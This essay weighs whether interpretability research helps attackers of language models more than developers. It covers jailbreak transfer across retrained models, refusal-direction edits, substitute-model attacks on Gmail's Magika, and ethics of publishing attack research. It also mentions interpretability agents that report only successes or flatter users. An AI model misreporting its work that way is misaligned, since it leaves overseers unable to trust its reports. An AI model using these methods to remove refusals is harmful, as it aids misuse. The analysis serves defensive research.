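Full understanding would remove most of the argument that interpretability helps attackers more. The developer would know every weakness in its model, so it would no longer have to infer safety from failed attacks or risk false confidence from examining only part of the model. It could fix what it can before anyone else sees the model, and an attacker who studied the deployed system would find only the weaknesses that remained.

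Some weaknesses would probably remain even if developers understood the model perfectly. A model that can help a chemist can also help a poisoner who asks the same question, and the developer can't work out from the model which of them is asking. Fixing that weakness may mean removing the useful ability too.

If attackers have their own copy of a model, full understanding favours them, because they could remove its refusals without harming anything else. Fine-tuning already gives them much of this ability, so the additional gain might be modest. The developer's best defence is to make sure before release that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers filtered information about biological threats out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps of training meant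 to restore it. A developer that fully understood its model could confirm that nothing dangerous had got through the filter.

It isn't clear that anyone can get close to this point. In 2023, researchers explained how small neural networks had learned a type of abstract algebra. In 2024, a second team argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. Barez and colleagues use this history to argue that even careful explanations are provisional. Those networks were far simpler than a commercial language model, so developers will probably stay in the middle of the table for a long time.

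### When AI agents do the work

Looking for ways to attack a system through its internals still requires very expert humans, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). AI agents could change this. Barez and colleagues describe agents that choose their own tools, run experiments on a model's activations and revise their explanations with little human help.

Agents would extend the Goldilocks zone to less skilled attackers, since people who can't apply a result could have an agent do it. They would also let more attackers discover the result without reading about it. Developers without an interpretability team, including the many small companies that adapt someone else's model, would gain in the same way.

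Reading a model's internals probably doesn't add much yet to what agents can do. Barez and colleagues report that agents investigating models don't clearly perform better with current interpretability tools than when they only test behaviour. The immediate effect of automation may be faster trial and error for both attackers and defenders.

Even if the tools improve, their mistakes will still hurt developers more than attackers, because developers will find them harder to catch. An AI agent that studies a model's internals can repeat the same error across every feature it labels, report only its successes, or tell its users what they seem to want to hear. An attacker's agent can discard bad explanations automatically, because the target model either complies or doesn't. A developer whose agent reports no remaining weaknesses has no equally simple way to check that report.

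Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts review a random sample of the explanations, such as 5%. For the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, that would be 1.5 million explanations. At five minutes each, the review would take about 125,000 hours, or more than 60 years of full-time work for one person. A smaller sample could still show how often the agent makes mistakes, but not where most of them are.

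Developers should be able to run more agents than most attackers, and to start earlier. But this advantage is limited if the two sides' discoveries are independent. If a model has 1,000 weaknesses, and the developer's agents find 90% of them while the attacker's find 10%, the attacker will still have about 10 that the developer missed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest one reason automation might favour defenders anyway. Two highly optimised tools may find more of the same flaws than two people working in their own ways would, which would leave fewer flaws that only the attacker knows. An attacker could respond by using an unusual tool, so a developer would do well to run several different agents rather than many copies of the best one.

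Garfinkel and Dafoe think defense would have a decisive advantage if defenders could find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appeared. This would be hard for AI companies, which release new models every few months and may introduce new weaknesses each time. The agents would have to search each version before release, and the company would have to be willing to delay the release if they found a serious flaw.

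## Does retraining make the attacker's knowledge obsolete?

A developer can replace its deployed model after an attacker has stolen or downloaded a copy. Suppose the attacker spends three months finding requests that a stolen model fails to refuse. If the developer releases a new version in the meantime, some of those requests may no longer work on it, and the attacker can't tell which ones by studying the old copy.

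Developers' ability to retrain the model could be the best reason to expect knowledge of its internals to help them more than attackers, at least when the target is the deployed system. The size of this advantage depends on how much of the model the developer changes and whether the attacker's discoveries relied on the part that changed.

### Three ways to change the model

The smallest change is to repeat post-training: the developer runs the same safety training on the same pretrained model, with the examples in a different order. This shows how much a model's weaknesses shift by chance, since there is no reason to expect the new order to fix any particular weakness.

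A developer that knows of a weakness can target it with post-training. Yeo and colleagues did this by training models to state the user's intent, which greatly weakened one rewording attack. But the developer has to know roughly what to fix, and an attacker won't reveal the weakness.

The largest change is a new pretraining run, followed by fresh post-training.

| Change | What stays the same | Cost for a model with 1 billion weights |
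|---|---|---|
| Repeated post-training | The pretrained model and the safety examples | About 30 GPU-hours |
| Targeted post-training | The pretrained model and most of the examples | Probably similar, plus the work of finding the weakness |
| New pretraining run | At most the data and the training method | About 745 GPU-hours, plus post-training |

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that post-training took less than four hours and pretraining about four days on a machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). Larger models take far more computing to train. Another group's pretraining runs for models with 7 billion weights took about 15,000 GPU-hours each on older hardware, and training a frontier model can cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

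No company would spend that much just to make a thief's knowledge obsolete. But developers pretrain new models anyway because customers want better ones, so the next generation provides this protection at no extra cost. Until then, the developer can use only post-training.

### Training the same model again and again

Chang and colleagues asked whether two models with the same training would be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They started with 75 models that another group had pretrained, three on each of 25 datasets. The three models for each dataset differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. This produced 150 models with 1 billion weights each.

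Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and an AI judge decided which replies were refusals. For each pair of models, the researchers then correlated how often each prompt avoided a refusal. A correlation of 1 would mean that the prompts that worked more often on one model also worked more often on the other, in exact proportion. They corrected the correlations for the noise from having only 20 replies per prompt.

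| What differs between the two models | Correlation | Best template stays best | Success of the strongest tenth of prompts, compared with the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training order | 0.984 | 67% | 99.4% |
| Post-training order or not, and pretraining run | 0.811 | 27% | 93.1% |
| Pretraining run and pretraining data | 0.779 | – | 91.9% |

Repeating post-training therefore leaves a model's weaknesses almost unchanged. A new pretraining run changes them noticeably, and also using new data changes them only a little more. The three kinds of retraining ranked in this order for all 25 data collections. The gap between repeated post-training and a new pretraining run also appeared in smaller models, with 150 million and 300 million weights.

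Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, similarly found that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from the pretrained model underneath.

Even retraining from the same seed didn't reproduce the same weaknesses. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, and the new models matched the original only slightly better than a model from a different seed would (an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814). Computers with many processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and the resulting tiny rounding differences grow during training. So an attacker who stole the complete training recipe, but not the weights, couldn't rebuild the developer's model to study its weaknesses.

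### Why strong jailbreaks still work

The figures for templates and for the strongest prompts seem to conflict. Chang and colleagues compared 91 templates, which are pieces of text that an attacker can wrap around different harmful requests. After a new pretraining run, both models had the same best template in only 27% of pairs of models. Yet the 322 prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on the other.

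Both can be true because an attacker loses little if the best attack drops to second or third place. Suppose one template works 80% of the time on the old model and another works 78%. On the new model, they might work 74% and 76% of the time. The ranking has changed, but an attacker who keeps using the first template has lost only six percentage points. Larger gaps sometimes reversed too. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on the first model, a new pretraining run reversed their order about 25% of the time, compared with 2% after repeated post-training.

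The correlation is similarly limited as a guide for attackers. It measures how well one model's pattern of weaknesses predicts another's across all 3,212 prompts, including many that seldom work on either model. An attacker can send only the prompts that worked very well.

Retraining looks more effective under a stricter measure. Chang and colleagues called a prompt reliable if it worked at least nine times in ten. Of the prompts reliable on one model, 75.0% were still reliable after repeated post-training, 60.9% after a new pretraining run, and 58.7% after a new pretraining run on different data. But the cut-off exaggerates the loss. A prompt that falls from 18 successes in 20 to 17 no longer counts as reliable, although an attacker would hardly notice the difference. This probably explains why a quarter of the reliable prompts failed the test after repeated post-training, even though the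 average success rate of the strongest prompts barely changed.

The 7% drop is the more relevant figure for an attacker who needs one working jailbreak. The stricter measure matters more if the attacker can make only one attempt, perhaps because the developer bans accounts quickly.

### What the experiment leaves open

These results come from models far smaller than any a leading developer would serve. The gap between repeated post-training and new pretraining was a little smaller at 1 billion weights than at 150 million or 300 million, but three sizes are too few to predict the gap in a model hundreds of times larger.

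The judge also counted too many replies as successes. It put the average success rate at 53%, but an audit of its labels lowered that to about 28%. Errors like this could distort the comparison, so two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies from four of the models by hand. Models that shared a pretraining run still agreed more closely, though the size of the difference was quite uncertain. A reply that doesn't refuse also may not give real help with something dangerous.

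The jailbreaks came from public collections, and nobody designed them for these models. Some probably became well known because they work on many models. An attack designed around the weights of the copy an attacker has might transfer less well.

The study also didn't test targeted repair. Chang and colleagues removed every prompt that overlapped too much with the safety training data, so their figures apply to jailbreaks that the developer hasn't trained against. They repeated part of the experiment with other public safety data and found almost the same gap. But all the models in that comparison had been trained on the new data, so the result doesn't show how many jailbreaks would survive a switch from the old data to the new.

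None of the jailbreaks in the study came from reading a model's internals, so the study is better evidence about an attacker who downloads known jailbreaks than about one who spends months inspecting features. A real new release would also differ from the old one in much more than its seed, since developers change the model's size, design and safety training all at once. I would be surprised if these changes improved transfer, but nobody has measured how much they reduce it.

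### When the attack was tuned to one model

A study of Gmail gives some idea of how retraining affects attacks that depend on a particular set of weights. Gmail used a small model called Magika to recognise the type of some attachments, so that the right malware scanner could check them. Google had published the model with the same weights that Gmail used. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) used these weights to find which few bytes of a file to change so that Magika would mistake its type.

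With ten bytes changed, the attack worked 90% of the time on the published model and 35% of the time on a version retrained with a different random seed. The true drop may be slightly larger, because elsewhere the paper reports 90% with only five bytes. Retraining defeated more than half of the attacks, a much bigger loss than the 7% for the strongest public jailbreaks. The two figures come from very different systems, but the contrast is consistent with attacks calculated from one model's weights depending on details that other models don't share.

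The attacker could recover most of this loss by training more models. Nasr and colleagues trained several substitutes with different seeds and looked for changes that fooled all of them. Even one extra model helped a lot, and with many, the attack was nearly as effective as it had been on the published weights. The attacker needed only files similar to Google's training data.

Magika is small enough for an attacker to train many times. An attacker with a copy of a language model can repeat its post-training with little compute and look for jailbreaks that work on every version. Preparing for a new pretraining run is much harder, because the attacker would have to pretrain several comparable models. They could use other companies' open models as substitutes. In 2023, researchers used open models to find jailbreaks that also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, even though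 these came from different developers and pretraining runs.

Nasr and colleagues tried several other defences. Changing the private model's design, or which parts of the file it read, made attacks harder but could not stop an attacker with enough substitute models. Training the model on examples of the attack lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training covered changes of up to ten bytes, and to below 90% when it covered fifteen.

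The defence that worked was to scramble each file with a secret key before the model read it, and to train the model on scrambled files. An attacker who trained 512 substitute models with other keys still needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Gmail now uses this defence.

The researchers aren't sure that scrambling would work for harder tasks, and it could easily ruin a language model's ability to read. But a developer's probes and text filters are other secrets that the weights don't reveal, and the developer can replace them without training a new model.

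### Similar models share weaknesses

Random seeds are one case of the broader question of how alike two models must be for a jailbreak to work on both. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied this in 20 open models from three families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion weights. They combined 33 jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers from every model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts.

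The similarity measure used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, it took the 100 others whose activations were closest in one model and counted how many were also among the closest in the other. Two models can score high on this measure even if their individual activations have completely different meanings.

Jailbreaks transferred better when they worked strongly on the first model and when the two models were similar. Some pairs with low similarity also shared many weaknesses, but no highly similar pair had weak transfer. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that models from one pretraining run shared nearly all their weaknesses. It also suggests that developers can't rely on a small update to protect a model from strong jailbreaks.

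Attackers can also update the copy they hold, which is more worrying for developers. Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitating model then transferred better to the model it imitated, even though the training included none of that model's answers to harmful requests.

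An attacker with an outdated copy might therefore be able to partly update it by asking the deployed system ordinary questions. Angell and colleagues tested this on only three pairs of models from different families. Within a family, similarity hardly rose, so an attacker whose copy already resembles the target may gain little. The developer can also look for accounts that collect tens of thousands of answers, and it already has commercial reasons to stop people from copying its models this way.

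Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should put more effort into safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers. I think the Gmail study supports the same conclusion.

### Internal findings go out of date faster

An attacker who studies a model's internals learns how they work, such as which activation pattern leads to a refusal, and also learns which inputs get past the refusals. Retraining can make the knowledge of the internals useless even though the inputs still work.

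*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains why with two imaginary models that give the same output for every input but store their information differently. The first model's output is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its list of activations for input x and w is a list of multipliers. The second model has activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and multipliers Qᵀw, where Q is a table of numbers that rearranges or mixes the activations. The Qs cancel out in the second model's output, so any input that fools the first model also fools the second.

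Now suppose someone adds a disturbance δ directly to the activations. The first model's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). These are generally different.

The toy model with three activations shows how different they can be. The disturbance of size 0.4 that lowered the burglar's score from 1.8 to 0.88 changes the three activations by about −0.35, +0.17 and −0.09. A second model could store the same three numbers in a different order, so that its multipliers are −1, 0.5 and 2 instead of 2, −1 and 0.5. The burglar's question would still score 1.8, but the same disturbance would raise the score to about 2.06, and the model would refuse more firmly.

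In a real layer with thousands of activations, a match by luck is very unlikely. If Q rotates the activations at random, the disturbance keeps on average about √(2/(πH)) of its original effect, where H is the number of activations. With 4,096 activations, that is a little over 1%, and half the time the disturbance pushes the output the wrong way.

Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in trained models. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Image changes that fooled one classifier usually fooled the others too, while changes to the activations mostly didn't. In language models, attacks that fed in specially chosen numbers instead of text also failed on other models, unless the two models' internal representations were closely aligned.

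Models from the same pretraining run seem to be aligned in this way. Chang and colleagues extracted the refusal direction from twelve of their models. Directions from the same pretraining run were almost identical, with an average similarity of 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For models from different runs on the same data, the average was about −0.02, and erasing another run's direction from a model had almost no effect on its refusals. The researchers could usually convert a direction from one run to work in another, but this required activations from both models, and anyone who has those can find the second model's direction directly.

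The attacker's map of their copy therefore probably remains accurate when the developer repeats post-training, but loses most of its direct value after a new pretraining run. That loss matters less for attacks on the deployed system, because users can only send it inputs. A jailbreak found with the map may still work after the map is out of date. None of these studies made the most relevant comparison, which is whether jailbreaks found by reading internals survive retraining better or worse than those found by plain search.

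The developer's knowledge goes out of date too. After a new pretraining run, the developer has to label the features again, retrain its probes and repeat its search for jailbreaks. But it has the new weights and can do this work before release, while the attacker would have to steal the model again.

### An attacker with twenty weaknesses

To see what these survival rates might mean in practice, suppose an attacker has found 20 requests that each work at least nine times in ten on their copy of the model, and that these requests survive retraining at the rates Chang and colleagues measured. Suppose the developer has also found ten of the same weaknesses through its own testing, and that targeted training removes 80% of the ones it knows about. The ten and the 80% are invented figures.

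Targeted training then removes eight of the 20. The ordinary effects of another round of post-training remove a quarter of the other 12, leaving nine.

| What the developer does | Calculation | Weaknesses that remain reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats post-training | 20 × 0.750 | 15 |
| Runs pretraining again on the same data | 20 × 0.609 | About 12 |
| Runs pretraining again on new data | 20 × 0.587 | About 12 |
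| Targets the ten weaknesses it knows | (20 − 8) × 0.750 | 9 |
| Runs pretraining again and targets all ten | (20 − 8) × 0.609 | About 7 |

Targeted training removes more of the weaknesses the attacker knows about here than a new pretraining run that costs about 25 times as much. If the developer knew about only five of those weaknesses, the two methods would do about equally well, each leaving 12 in place. Interpretability therefore makes the ability to retrain more valuable if it helps the developer find the same weaknesses as the attacker.

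Every option in the table leaves the attacker with something that works. If each weakness survives a new pretraining run independently, the chance that all 20 disappear is less than one in 100 million. To have an even chance of eliminating them all, the developer would have to reduce each one's chance of survival to about 3%. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic for the developer, because several requests may exploit the same gap. In the extreme case where all 20 depend on one gap, a new pretraining run has a 39% chance of removing all of them.

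Retraining does leave the attacker unsure which requests still work. All 20 still succeed on the copy the attacker holds, so the attacker has to test them on the deployed system, where each failure may attract attention. If 12 still work and the attacker picks at random, there is only a 5% chance that the first three attempts all fail. If seven still work, the chance is 25%. Retraining is therefore more useful when the developer also watches for suspicious requests and bans the accounts behind them.

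Frequent updates don't necessarily shorten the attacker's list further. If the developer starts each round of post-training from the same pretrained model, every version is as closely related to the attacker's copy as the last one was. So if 15 of the 20 weaknesses survive one round, about 15 should work on each later version, though not always the same 15. The number shouldn't fall to about 11 after a second round and eight after a third. Targeted repairs, however, can accumulate if the developer keeps the old training examples when it adds new ones.

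Retraining also doesn't make the model safer overall unless something in the training has improved. A new pretraining run may remove eight weaknesses from the attacker's list and introduce others that nobody has found yet. The developer still gains, because the attacker can't look for the new weaknesses in the old weights and has to go back to trying inputs on the deployed system.

Retraining can make the attacker's knowledge obsolete only if the developer replaces the model before the attacker uses it. Someone who steals the weights and uses what they find within a week is attacking the same model they studied. An attacker can also keep targeting an old version for as long as the developer offers it to customers who don't want to switch, and one who can steal each new version never falls behind.

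### The copy that retraining can't reach

Retraining the deployed system does not change the attacker's copy. An edit that removed the copy's refusals will keep working for as long as the files exist, and what the attacker learns about the copy will remain true.

A stolen copy of a model keeps its abilities as better models appear, and some kinds of harm require only a fixed level of ability. If the model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen when it was stolen, it still can after the developer has replaced it. But a criminal who wants the most capable assistant available may eventually switch to a newer open-weight model.

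## Should attack-relevant interpretability results be published?

Researchers cannot withdraw a published result once others have copied it, so those who find something an attacker could use have to decide before publishing how much to release. They can release some parts of a project and withhold others. One project may produce a method, software, a dataset and a working attack, and each of these helps different people.

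### What there is to publish

Franco and colleagues published a general method for tracing which parts of a model cause it to attend to one word while processing another. The method needs only a single run of the model, with no stand-in network or comparison prompts. Developers and attackers can both use such a method on any model whose weights they have, but both need to do further work to find a weakness.

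Methods for changing a model can do harm more directly. Barez and colleagues point out that the techniques for correcting a false belief in a model can also insert one, and that more precise tampering is harder to notice. Someone could alter an open-weight model this way and pass it on as the original.

A software tool makes a method available to people who couldn't have applied it from the paper, such as small companies with no interpretability team or the users of the one-command program that removes refusals. That program does almost all of an attacker's work, while a tool that only displays a model's features leaves most of it to the attacker.

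Researchers can also publish labelled features for a specific model, a finding about its safeguards (for example, that it fails to refuse one kind of request), or a working exploit, such as a successful jailbreak or an edited copy of the weights.

| Publication | Defenders who gain most | Attackers who gain most |
|---|---|---|
| General method | Developers and academics who can apply it to their own models | Skilled attackers with any model's weights |
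| Tool | Small companies without specialists | Unskilled attackers, if the tool completes an attack |
| Labelled features for a named model | Outside researchers who can't afford to produce them | Attackers with that model's weights |
| Finding about its safeguards | The model's developer, if it didn't already know | Attackers able to search for the weakness |
| Working exploit | The developer, and customers who doubted the weakness was real | Anyone with the right access |

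A developer can test its model just as well against an exploit that a researcher sends privately, so publishing the exploit adds little to that testing. Publication helps defenders more when the result is a general method, because a researcher can't privately send it to everyone who might use it to protect a model.

### Closing some of the research

In 2023, several AI safety researchers argued that some interpretability work should stay private. They worried more about helping companies build more powerful models than about helping people attack existing ones.

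In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares (2023) supported interpretability research but encouraged researchers to keep private any understanding that could significantly advance AI capabilities. He guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights, and he accepted that secrecy would slow research and hinder the field's growth. He wanted researchers at different organisations to form a network, share results freely within it, and promise not to use them to build more capable systems.

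Mckernon (2023), writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, reached a similar view in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*. Mckernon argues that the right choice varies between projects and over time, so researchers should decide case by case and may sometimes do best to share a result only with selected people. As evidence of the danger, Mckernon quotes Marius Hobbhahn and a co-author, who reported that two papers on improving AI models cited Anthropic's interpretability work as a core motivation. Two papers are not much evidence, though the field was young.

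These proposals don't carry over well to attacks. The companies that build the most capable models also have to repair those models' weak refusals. Their staff could hardly promise not to advance capabilities, so Soares's network might keep an attack-relevant result from the people best able to act on it.

Research that seems safe with respect to one of the two worries can also be risky with respect to the other. Mckernon considers very detailed work on one specific model fairly safe because it is unlikely to help anyone build a better model, but it may be the most useful research for an attacker who has that model's weights.

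Barez and colleagues consider attackers but conclude that dual use does not justify restricting interpretability research. Openness lets outsiders repeat and examine results, and discover failures that might otherwise stay hidden. However, they also tell researchers to avoid publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour "when warranted", and to work with developers before releasing details of how a deployed model fails. This advice is consistent if researchers publish by default and withhold details only in exceptional cases, but Barez and colleagues don't say what would warrant an exception.

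### "The result is already public"

Papers that describe attacks usually include an ethics statement, and many give similar arguments for publishing. Some of the examples below come from research that doesn't examine model internals, but the same arguments apply.

Shi and colleagues say that the attack they tested on a model with 320 billion weights was not new. Other researchers had published the recipe and working code in 2024, anyone could download the original model, and an edited version was already online. If attackers already have all of this, a paper that repeats it does not help them.

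The argument is weaker when applied to what the paper added. The usual way of applying the recipe had barely worked on this model, so some attackers who knew the earlier research would have failed. Shi and colleagues admit that their engineering details make the attack easier to reproduce. OrcaRouter, the company whose research programme produced the paper, had also chosen to publish the edited model on its account.

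*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how well models keep refusing over long conversations, gives a similar reason for not notifying Anthropic, Google and OpenAI before publication. Its jailbreaks relied on well-known ways of framing a request, such as presenting it as academic work or a simulation. Yet the study withholds the exact prompts because they could help attackers. If the exact prompts would help attackers more than the general strategy does, they might have helped the developers too.

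Collecting attack techniques that are already public can also make them more useful to attackers. *MechAudit-40* (2026) examines 40 ways of attacking language models within one framework, and acknowledges in its ethics section that bringing together techniques previously scattered across papers and code repositories makes harmful attacks easier to reproduce.

Small contributions also add up. Suppose each of ten successive papers reduces the work an attack takes by 20%, compared with what was already public. Each paper's own effect is modest, but together they reduce the work by 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Each published paper also becomes part of the public baseline against which the next one is judged.

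Someone who steals a private model has access to public methods whether or not another paper describes them. A public finding about one open model is less useful to the thief, who still has to work out whether the stolen model has the same weakness.

### "It needs white-box access"

*Leveraging Association Context Retrieval in Knowledge Editing to Build White-Box Attacks* (2026) describes a way to edit open models so that they refuse less often. It argues that needing direct access to the weights "substantially limits" the attack's use against production systems. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) say more carefully that white-box methods are "not immediately available" to bad actors on frontier models with private weights.

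This is correct while the weights stay private, but the paper will still be available if they are stolen or leaked. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that this happens to a given developer. The chance that it happens at least once is then about 23% over five years and 40% over ten. The 5% is invented, and the true figure could be much higher for a developer that a determined state prioritizes targeting.

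A general method from an old paper can be useful on whatever model a thief steals, but a map of one model's features is probably of little direct use on a successor with a new pretraining run. So the argument applies more strongly to specific results about a closed model than to general methods. But only the developer, or outsiders to whom it gives access, can produce those specific results.

The argument also doesn't cover the open models on which both papers ran their experiments. Companies use open-weight models in production. Although an attacker can't edit the copy a company serves, they can download another copy, edit it and misuse it. If the concern is that a model could help someone make weapons, the production system may not matter at all.

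White-box research can lead to attacks that don't require access to a model's weights. A researcher may need the weights to discover why a model fails to refuse a type of request, but a reader can then try that type of request in an ordinary chat window. Earlier research used open models' weights to find jailbreaks that also worked on closed models. A paper that argues its result is safer to publish because the research required the weights should therefore state whether an attacker would need them too.

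### "Attackers have easier ways"

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (2024) argued that its method of editing a model's weights to remove refusals added little risk, because people could already remove them by fine-tuning. That is probably true for any group able to steal a frontier model's weights. It is less true for unskilled attackers, and it would stop being true if developers made refusals survive further training. The argument also doesn't cover attacks on deployed models, whose weights attackers usually can't change.

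If attackers don't need a result because they have an easier method, then a defence against the attack based on that result won't stop them either. A paper that argues attackers have easier methods therefore has to be useful to defenders in some other way. The refusal direction was, because later researchers used it to examine retrained models and compare pretraining runs, which is scientific work that offers attackers very little.

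*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) makes a related argument, that attackers will find weaknesses by themselves. Its ethics statement calls withholding the findings "security through obscurity."

The slogan applies well when the attacker has a copy of the model, because they have unlimited time to search it for weaknesses. Delaying the attacker can be more useful when the target is a deployed system. Suppose an attacker would need eight months to find a weakness without the paper, but the developer replaces the model after six. Secrecy then prevents the attack, unless the new model has the same weakness. Strong jailbreaks often survive in new models, so developers can't rely on a replacement to remove the weakness.

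### "Defenders need it more"

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* acknowledges that its method may help adversaries in the short term but expresses hope that publication will contribute to defence in the long term. Many ethics statements justify publication this way, but few identify the defenders or explain how they will use the result.

Shi and colleagues argue that publication helps defenders more than attackers, for two reasons. First, an audit that looks for the relevant parts of the model by their usual names would examine only 0.7% of them and report no error, and the paper explains how to avoid this. Second, some refusals survived every edit, and developers might be able to build on these.

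Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the advice about audits helps attackers just as much, writing that the fix is the same in both directions. Attackers can probably use it sooner, because editing a model takes them minutes, while designing a better safeguard could take a developer months. The surviving refusals are more promising for defence, but nobody knows yet what causes them. The paper makes a good case that defenders gain something, but doesn't show that they gain more than attackers.

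The case for publication is weaker when attackers already have copies of a model, because better safeguards can protect only later models. Suppose that publishing a result leads to two more serious attacks a year using the old copies, and that the improved safeguards prevent one attack a year on later models for ten years. If the old copies stay useful to attackers for three years, publication causes six attacks and prevents ten. If they stay useful for ten years, it causes 20 and still prevents only ten. People who disagree about publication may therefore be disagreeing about how quickly an old model stops being dangerous.

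### Do researchers produce the defences?

The long-term benefit also depends on someone developing defenses. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that the field rewards people more for breaking AI systems than for protecting them.

Zhang took 16 surveys, each on a part of AI security, and sorted the papers they cite into attacks and defenses. Removing duplicates left 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In 15 further surveys that allowed a comparison, the ratio averaged 2.15 to 1.

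The overall ratio of attack papers to defense papers depends heavily on which surveys are included. Counting duplicates, the 16 surveys cite 787 attack papers and 563 defense papers, a ratio of 1.4. Leaving out one survey of attacks that use only a model's outputs, which cites 172 attack papers and five defense papers, lowers the ratio to 1.1. Leaving out a survey of mathematically certified defenses instead raises it to 1.9. Some of the labels are also debatable. Zhang counts tools that prevent facial recognition as attacks, although their users might call them protection.

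It is also unclear whether interpretability has the same imbalance, because Zhang didn't study it separately. Of the 16 surveys, the closest to interpretability is about explaining models' decisions in adversarial settings, and it cites 68 defense papers and 50 attack papers. But four surveys about language models cite a total of 156 attack papers and 86 defense papers, though some papers may be counted more than once. Among the works in the 16 surveys, attack papers outnumber defense papers by about two to one at security conferences, but by only 332 to 297 at AI conferences.

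Zhang's explanation of the imbalance is more persuasive than the ratio itself. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to work on many models, against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system much slower or less useful. Each new model also gives attack researchers another target. A university laboratory can show that a product is vulnerable, but it usually can't repair and maintain it. Companies can, but they have reasons to keep their defences private, so part of the gap may come from good defensive work that is never published.

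One objection Zhang considers is that attack research has to come first, because defences built before anyone understands the threats may be weak or misleading. Zhang accepts this for some newer areas but finds it less convincing where researchers have been mapping attacks for years, and points out that the gap widened as the field grew. The objection is probably stronger in interpretability, where researchers still disagree about how refusal works.

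The other objection is that the field already has enough ideas for defences but lacks the engineering to make them work in real products. Zhang agrees that this may be true in some areas, but replies that other people can't test or improve defences that companies keep to themselves.

Zhang doesn't want fewer attack papers and offers no specific way to encourage more defense papers. As a modest step, researchers who publish a weakness could test a repair in the same paper. Even a partial repair would save other defenders time, and the result would show whether the claim that "defenders need it more" is realistic.

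### Publishing part of a result

Many researchers choose something between full publication and silence.

| Study | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Findings and a full description of the method | Software, the fitted refusal direction and the selection of prompts |
| *MechAudit-40* | References to sources, overall results and harmless examples | A ready-to-use collection of attacks |
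| *ADVERSA* | The general strategies that worked | Exact prompts and descriptions of two test objectives |
| *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* | Experimental set-up and most prompts | Exact tasks, grading rules and some examples |

Shi and colleagues withhold their software because it would work on any mixture-of-experts model, while the edited weights already online are just one model. That distinction seems right. Their description still contains everything a skilled team needs to rebuild the software, so withholding the software mainly affects people with less skill. That may be worthwhile, because many more people made uncensored models after somebody packaged the earlier edit as a single command.

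Withholding the fitted direction achieves much less. The direction applies to only one model, and anyone who wants that model without most of its refusals can download the edited version. The prompts for the main edit also came from a public test set. Shi and colleagues did publish the names of the categories in which refusals survived, reasoning that the names help defenders and don't help an attacker remove those refusals. An attacker could still learn from the names when to use a different method, such as fine-tuning, but most attackers would discover that within a few minutes of using the model.

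The references in *MechAudit-40* lead to public sources, so a patient attacker could reassemble much of the collection. The references save them some searching, but they would still have to put together working attacks themselves. *Leveraging Association Context Retrieval in Knowledge Editing to Build White-Box Attacks* withholds large numbers of harmful outputs, but this precaution is less useful because the paper explains the method, and someone with their own copy of the model can use it to generate the outputs.

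*ADVERSA* lets researchers request the withheld material from its author, so others can check the results without the prompts becoming fully public. But one author has to decide which requests come from genuine researchers, has no obvious way to verify this, and can't control what happens to the files afterwards. A shared archive with its own reviewers might do this better, though attackers would have a reason to steal a collection of working attacks.

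Partial release works best if defenders can use the published details and attackers mainly need the withheld ones. A description of how refusals fail may be enough for a developer, which already has its own model, prompts and engineers. A skilled attacker has much the same resources, so withholding details mostly hinders unskilled attackers.

### What secrecy costs

Withholding details makes a result harder to check. Shi and colleagues admit that readers can verify their work only from the written description and will need engineering effort to rebuild the system. Checking matters because interpretability results are often wrong or incomplete. When researchers explained how small networks had learned abstract algebra, other teams corrected the explanation twice, which they could hardly have done without the details of the original work. If the first explanation of a safeguard stays private,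 a developer could build a defence around a mistake that an outsider would have noticed.

Secrecy also reduces the number of people who improve the tools. A commenter on Soares's post argues that people underestimate this effect when they imagine interpretability as one great insight, rather than a technology like the car, which improved through thousands of small changes by people who used it. The commenter would accept AI progress that is six months faster in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models. This is a strong reason to publish methods of examining models but a poor one to publish a working jailbreak, because the developer can repair the weakness without thousands of people practising the attack.

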